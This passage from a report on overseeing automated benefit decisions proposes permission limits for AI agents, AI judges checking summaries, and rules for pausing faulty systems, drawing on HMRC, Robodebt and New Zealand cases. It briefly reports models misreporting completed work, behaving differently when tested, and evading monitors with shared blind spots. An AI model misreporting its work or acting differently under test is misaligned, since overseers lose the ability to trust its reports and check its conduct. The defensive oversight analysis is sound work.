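An AI agent can take actions as well as write text. Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, described using one to pursue a tax refund. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. According to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, she warned that an agent with a person's login can have all of that person's access, even if the person wants help with only a few tasks. Similarly, an agent that works through an agency official's account could do anything the official can, so it needs its own account with fewer powers.

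| Act at the example office | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Read the file of the claim in hand | Agent |
| Ask for a missing payslip | Agent, once for each document |
| Draft a notice | Agent, but an official sends it |
| Approve the amount claimed on an unflagged claim | Agent, with random checks afterwards |
| Change bank details | An official, after contacting the claimant |
| Reduce, stop or refuse a payment | A named official, who signs after reading the evidence |
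| Change the agent's permissions, instructions or log | The technical team, with the director's approval |

Acts that are hard to undo or that leave someone without money need a signature. Payslip requests are limited because small permitted acts can add up to a refusal. An agent that kept asking for documents until a claimant gave up would have denied the claim without a signature.

The payment system itself should enforce these limits, because a model told not to stop payments may not always follow that instruction. Rao and colleagues cite reports of false claims and security exploits after launch, and say that monitors still struggle to identify deceptive behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, a model falsely told simulated users that it had booked their tickets. The office should therefore compare an agent's account of its work with records that the agent cannot edit, such as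 the payment system's own.

Tests before launch may not show how an agent will behave in use, because some models have detected that they were being tested. The office can make its test cases look like ordinary claims and compare the results with those from a random sample of live claims. Suppose the model is right on 94% of 500 settled cases but only 88% of 500 live ones. That gap, which is more than three standard errors, might mean that the model behaves differently in tests, but the live claims could also be harder, or the settled cases could have leaked into the training data. Whatever the reason, the director should stop quoting 94% as the system's accuracy.

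Gleason also wants performance measures to cover whether a service passes cases to a human when it should. For the office, this means including test cases that the agent should hand over, such as a letter suggesting the claimant is in danger, and counting how often the agent hands them over.

### Using AI to monitor AI

If an agent takes 12 actions on each of 100,000 claims a year, the log gains 1.2 million entries. At a minute each, reading them would take 20,000 hours, twice as long as the office spends on all its reviews. Staff shortages make this harder, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Caputo also notes that the federal government is shrinking its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. He sees AI as part of the solution, because courts, Congress and the public could use it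 to search large records of agency decisions at much lower cost.

An agency might have a second model, called a judge, read each output and flag the doubtful ones. The agency first has to compare the judge's decisions with human ones. Suppose experts check 500 of the summaries that a language model wrote for the example office and find faults in 45, the same 9% rate as in the Home Office pilot.

| | Experts found a fault | Experts found none |
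|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the summary | 36 | 23 |
| Judge passes it | 9 | 432 |

The judge catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These rates are more useful than its 93.6% overall agreement with the experts, because a judge that passed every summary would agree with them on 91%. The sample contains only 45 faulty summaries, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

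Even so, such a judge would help staff find many more faulty summaries. Among 10,000 summaries, about 900 would be faulty. The judge would flag about 1,180, and staff who read those would find 720 of the faulty ones. If they read 1,180 summaries at random, they would find about 106.

The danger is the 180 faults that the judge misses. Two models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes, so one may accept a false claim that the other wrote. A second judge may not help. If each judge misses 20% of faults independently of the other, only 4% get past both, or 36 of the 900. If they miss the same ones, all 180 still get through. The office can use the 45 known faults to check how often the judges miss the same ones. Independent judges would both miss about two of the 45, so if both miss the same seven, the second judge adds little.

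Two industry cases described earlier suggest that shared failure is a risk. OpenAI's automated evaluations missed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, and in the 2026 study by Nie and colleagues, Meta's main scoring model gave a higher score to a less engaging chatbot. Meta's second scoring model, trained on different data, did not. An agency therefore has some reason to choose a judge that comes from another supplier and was trained differently, although one case cannot show how much this helps.

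A judge with different training can still fail if it works from the same incomplete record. Solozobov calls this kind of problem a "cascade of uncertainty", in which a gap in one layer of monitoring weakens every layer that depends on it. If the first model and the judge both receive a transcript with a page missing, neither will detect the omission in the summary. Someone would have to check the original interview to find it.

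Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. The example office could reasonably let the judge choose most of what staff read, and have experts check a random 500 of the summaries it passed against the original documents. They should find about ten faulty ones. If they find 25, the judge is missing far more than it did at launch, and the office has to test it again before relying on it. At an hour each, these checks take 500 hours a year, a twentieth of the time the office already spends on reviews.

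## Suspension, redress and outside review

An agency can often repair a faulty system without shutting it down. When it cannot, it must decide what to stop and for how long. Stopping everything can do more harm than the fault, because claimants wait for their money while officials process their claims by hand.

### Weighing a stop at the example office

Suppose an update to the example office's software wrongly stops 60 claimants' payments each week, and the office takes an average of eight weeks to correct each error. Every week the software keeps running then leaves claimants without payment for a combined 60 × 8 = 480 weeks.

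If the office switches the software off, officials must check all of the roughly 1,920 claims that arrive each week. The reviewers have about 192 hours a week. At 15 minutes a claim they can decide about 770, so 1,150 claims join the queue each week. If the repair takes four weeks, claims left over from the first week wait 3.5 weeks on average, those from the next week 2.5 weeks, and so on. Even if the repaired software clears the queue at once, claimants go without payment for a total of

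1,150 × (3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 9,200 weeks

| Length of repair | Weeks without payment if the software keeps running | Weeks without payment if officials check every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 240 | about 140 |
| One week | 480 | about 580 |
| Four weeks | 1,920 | 9,200 |

Manual checking becomes a worse choice as the repair gets longer, because the harm from the queue grows with the square of the repair time, while the harm from the fault grows only in proportion to it. In this case, manual checking is better only if the repair takes less than about six days. During a four-week repair, officials would have to decide about 1,680 claims a week to do no worse than the faulty software. That would take 420 hours a week, or six or seven more full-time staff. If the office cannot find them at short notice, it cannot realistically return to manual work.

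The office could instead pay every claim as submitted and check it later, so nobody would wait. Reviewers normally find about 58 errors a week, so about 230 would go uncorrected until after the repair. Some claimants would then have to pay money back, which would do some harm, but the office could spread out the repayments. This option suits small regular benefits better than large one-off payments, which fraudsters might target during the pause. The office would also need the legal power to pay before it checks.

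These calculations only help with questions of accuracy. If the office learns that it has no legal power to make a certain kind of decision, it must stop making such decisions.

### How three systems went wrong

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began to use Home Office records of air travel to look for parents who had moved abroad. It immediately suspended payments to the claimants it flagged and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By late July 2026, according to HMRC's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, it had confirmed about 14,400 of them as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible.

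The method had worked better in a 2024 pilot. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff in the pilot first checked payroll records for evidence of a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too difficult for them. Working-level staff at a workshop therefore moved the check to the end of the process. No senior official was in charge of the exercise.

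The data had changed too, because the Home Office now searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change. The share of claimants matched had stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed only after the rollout began.

The travel records list intended journeys, including cancelled ones. One family booked a flight but never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or, in Northern Ireland, across the land border.

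The Commonwealth Ombudsman confirmed that in Australia, both the software and the officials who used it kept applying the old law after April 2022. Services Australia, which makes the payments, had come close to identifying the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 it asked the employment department what removing the word "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department answered that existing processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

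In New Zealand, the software followed the law, but the law contained a mistake. A 2025 change required many people on benefits to confirm their circumstances every year. Officials forgot to exempt a winter energy payment for pensioners and veterans, and the Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended 16,720 of these payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. When staff and claimants asked about the suspensions, the ministry replied that the system was operating as intended under the legislation, which was technically correct.

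The same change also produced more paperwork than the ministry could process. The ministry admitted in the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error* that some payments stopped even though people had sent the information in time. The stoppages affected 2,460 main benefits and 11,990 supplements, such as help with housing costs.

| | Britain | Australia | New Zealand |
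|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | HMRC dropped a check that had worked in the pilot | Software and officials kept applying the old law | The law covered a payment by mistake, and staff could not keep up with the forms |
| Who noticed | HMRC, from a rise in phone calls, and journalists | Outside lawyers working on another question | A member of staff |
| How long it took | About two months to notice, then two to four weeks to change the process | 17 months to notice, then almost 10 months to pause | 15 weeks for the winter payment problem to reach senior managers |
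| Wrongly affected | About 14,400 families | 964 people | Over 30,000 payments |
| Money paid back | Backdated payments, plus £3,200 in compensation to 51 people | $872,964 to 604 people by December 2025 | $2.5 million in arrears, with no compensation |

Finding each mistake required a different comparison. HMRC could have found its mistake by comparing the rollout with the pilot, and the Australian agencies could have found theirs by comparing the software with the statute. In New Zealand, someone had to compare the statute with the policy behind it.

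A monitor that compared later decisions with those at launch would not have caught Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against benefit claimants until 2019 by averaging their yearly income over every fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The monitor would have found no drift, because the decisions at launch used the same unlawful method.

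### A rule for stopping

Limits set in advance could have made a large difference in Britain. The National Audit Office published HMRC's weekly figures, some of which are below.

| Week starting | New enquiries | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13 |
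| 20 October | 5,240 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 16 |

In the nine weeks before 29 September, calls never rose above 10 per 100 open enquiries. If HMRC had set that as a limit, it would have paused at the start of October. HMRC suspended payments to more than 14,000 of the 23,794 claimants after that point.

A good limit is easy to choose with hindsight, and calls can rise for harmless reasons, so a breach should lead to a short pause and a sample check. HMRC later found evidence of work in Britain for 22% of the people it had suspended, so a sample of 200 would have included about 45 of them. Results by region would also have helped, because 90% of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible, compared with 61% overall. HMRC tracked complaints only as a total for all its child benefit checks, and that total did not rise.

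HMRC also gained little by suspending payments before it heard from the families. Paying the 9,300 ineligible families for one more month, at the current rate of £27.05 a week for one child, would have cost about £1.1 million, less than 2% of the £60 million HMRC estimates the exercise saved. Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

Australia's employment department had an official with the power to stop payment cancellations, but no rule on how much doubt should lead her to do so. After outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, the department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought the draft was reason enough to act, and that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that it was wrong. The July pause did not cover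 a separate provision, under which another 45 people automatically lost payments before the department paused it in September 2024.

The example office could adopt a rule like this before launch:

1. The head of quality can pause all stopped or reduced payments alone, but only the director can lift the pause.
2. The office pauses within five working days if a lawyer advises, even in a draft, that a kind of decision is probably unlawful.
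3. A pause covers every route by which the software can stop a payment.
4. No payment stops because of a missed deadline while the claimant's papers are waiting in the office.
5. After a pause, the office restarts with a small number of cases.

HMRC roughly followed the last point when it restarted in March 2026. It opened 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

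A pause can also show that the office permanently needs more staff. Australia's government has announced $44 million to fix its system, most of which will pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

### Finding and repaying everyone affected

Many people who wrongly lose money never complain, so the agency has to look for them. Suppose the faulty version at the example office ran for ten weeks and wrongly stopped 600 payments. If the office stored the version number and the data behind each decision, it can run the corrected version on all 19,200 claims from those weeks. Officials then read only the files where the result changes. At 15 minutes a file, this takes about 150 hours if few results change beyond those 600.

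Without those records, officials would have to reopen all 19,200 claims. At the same rate, that would take 4,800 hours, almost half the time the office spends on reviews in a year. If nobody knew when the fault began, they might have to reopen far more. The office must also store the data as they were on the day of the decision, because an employer may since have corrected someone's earnings.

Rerunning claims exposes faults in the software, but the agency needs another source of data to find faults in the data itself. HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on people whose payments it had suspended, and by mid-November 2025 it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

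HMRC had more difficulty counting everyone affected. In January 2026 it reported that it had restored about 17,000 claims and found 1,109 claimants ineligible, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC then discovered errors in how it had recorded the data. Its corrected figures for January are 13,100 eligible and 5,000 ineligible. Both sets of figures total about 18,100, so HMRC had apparently recorded about 3,900 ineligible claimants as eligible.

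The corrected figures could still mislead anyone who read them too early. In December 2025, 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February the share had risen to 41% because ineligible claims took longer to confirm. The final figure is also uncertain because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably made the eligibility check easier to pass.

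In August 2026 New Zealand's ministry said that it had repaid everyone affected by the processing delays but could not say how many people that was. It said the information was in individual client files, the Otago Daily Times reported. An agency that cannot count the people affected can hardly be sure that it has repaid them all. The ministry's review produced figures in September, so a count was possible. That count may be incomplete, because the newspaper has since published *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended*.

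Once the agency has found the people affected, it should pay them without making them apply. Australia's employment department reviewed all 985 unlawful cancellations and, by December 2025, had recommended compensation in 651 cases. Those it had paid by then received about $1,445 on average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) calls this approach unfair because people had to retrieve old information to support any further claim, even though the agency had made the error. Many would have struggled to do this, as about a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness.

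Some of the people who lost their payments might have lost them even if an official had considered their circumstances, as the law required. No official did, and those circumstances are very hard to reconstruct years later. The agency caused that uncertainty, so it seems fairer for the agency to bear the cost.

Backdated payments also do not cover overdraft fees or missed rent payments. HMRC pays compensation to people who can show financial loss or distress, and 51 people had received about £63 each by April 2026. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that the exercise did limited harm, but few people may know they can claim. A flat £25 for each of the 14,400 eligible families would have cost £360,000, or 0.6% of the estimated savings. New Zealand's ministry paid no compensation because the law does not authorise it.

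Finally, the agency should look for related faults. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under another provision, citing a Guardian article that reported unlawful cancellations affecting more than 300,000 people.

### What outside bodies can see and compel

| Outside check | What it can see | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Internal papers and data on a whole programme | Nothing directly; it recommends changes | Seldom looks at individual claims |
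| Ombudsman | Complaints, files and internal emails | Nothing directly; it can declare that an agency broke the law | Depends on what the agency recorded |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring | Binding orders, including an end to a rule | Needs someone able to sue, and can take years |
| Public register | What agencies enter in it | Nothing | Lists systems, not wrong decisions |
| Journalists | People who come forward, leaks and published data | Nothing, though others may follow up | Cannot count the cases nobody reports |

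The National Audit Office was able to trace the missing payroll check to a shortage of experienced staff because it had access to HMRC's unpublished documents. An outsider with only the letters that families received could not have done this. HMRC has said it will implement all the resulting recommendations.

The Australian Ombudsman's case shows how much outside review depends on the agency's cooperation. In 2022 Parliament told the employment department to issue rules on fairness and transparency in its digital services. More than three years later the department still had not issued them, because it was waiting for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued its own rules and revised them later, but he could only recommend that it do so.

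Courts have more power. Since 2020 South Africa has paid the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, to people with almost no other income. From 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money received for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The system would also have removed some ineligible people, so the fall alone does not measure how many eligible people it refused.

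The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, started a court case in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. An audit office or ombudsman could not have invalidated them. But the government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026, more than four years after the regulations took effect, which is too long to wait for someone who needs the grant to buy food.

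HMRC says its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, so a public register of automated decisions might have omitted the exercise and failed to reveal the British problem. Registers are more useful for noticing that an agency has published nothing about a system it is known to use.

Journalists acted faster than the National Audit Office, which began its inquiry after articles in The Detail and the Guardian, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that the chair of the Treasury Committee called removing the check a "costly error". But journalists and members of parliament usually have to rely on the agency's own numbers, such as HMRC's mistaken figure of 17,000. In New Zealand, the prime minister told Parliament he was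 confident that no main benefits had wrongly stopped because of delays or errors. Weeks later, the ministry counted 2,460 that had.

### Whether outside review comes too late

One possible objection to outside review is that it comes after the harm has happened, and the dates in two cases support this. The National Audit Office reported almost eight months after HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries, and the Ombudsman reported 13 months after the Australian department had paused its cancellations.

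Internal monitoring can catch many errors. Between 2020 and 2024, the Australian department's staff found five other software errors. Two of these affected 1,165 people, more than the unlawful cancellations did, by keeping them too long in the stage where they could lose money. Technical staff identified one of the two in April 2020, but the fix came only in 2023. The fixes then caused another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties.

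In all of these errors, the software did not do what the department intended, so staff could find the fault by testing it. The automatic cancellations, however, worked as intended. The department's quality checks missed the problem because the people who ran them assumed the process was lawful, and it took outside lawyers to question that.

In the other two countries, the agencies learned of the problems from claimants or staff, not from formal monitoring. HMRC's performance measures covered ineligible claims and money saved, so the first sign of trouble was phone calls from claimants. In New Zealand, an employee raised the winter payment problem on 30 April 2026, but senior managers did not hear of it until 13 August. An outside body that staff could contact directly might have shortened that delay.

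Outside review can also protect people who are not yet affected. The Australian department paused two more kinds of penalty in March 2025, a month after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, although its own legal review may have been the reason. The Ombudsman could have started sooner. ACOSS (2025), a welfare group, says he acted on its complaint of December 2024, and the department had briefed his office only the week before. He thinks the department should have told him when it paused the cancellations in July 2024. An agency could automatically notify its ombudsman on the day it pauses a system. In Australia, this would have alerted his office almost five months earlier.
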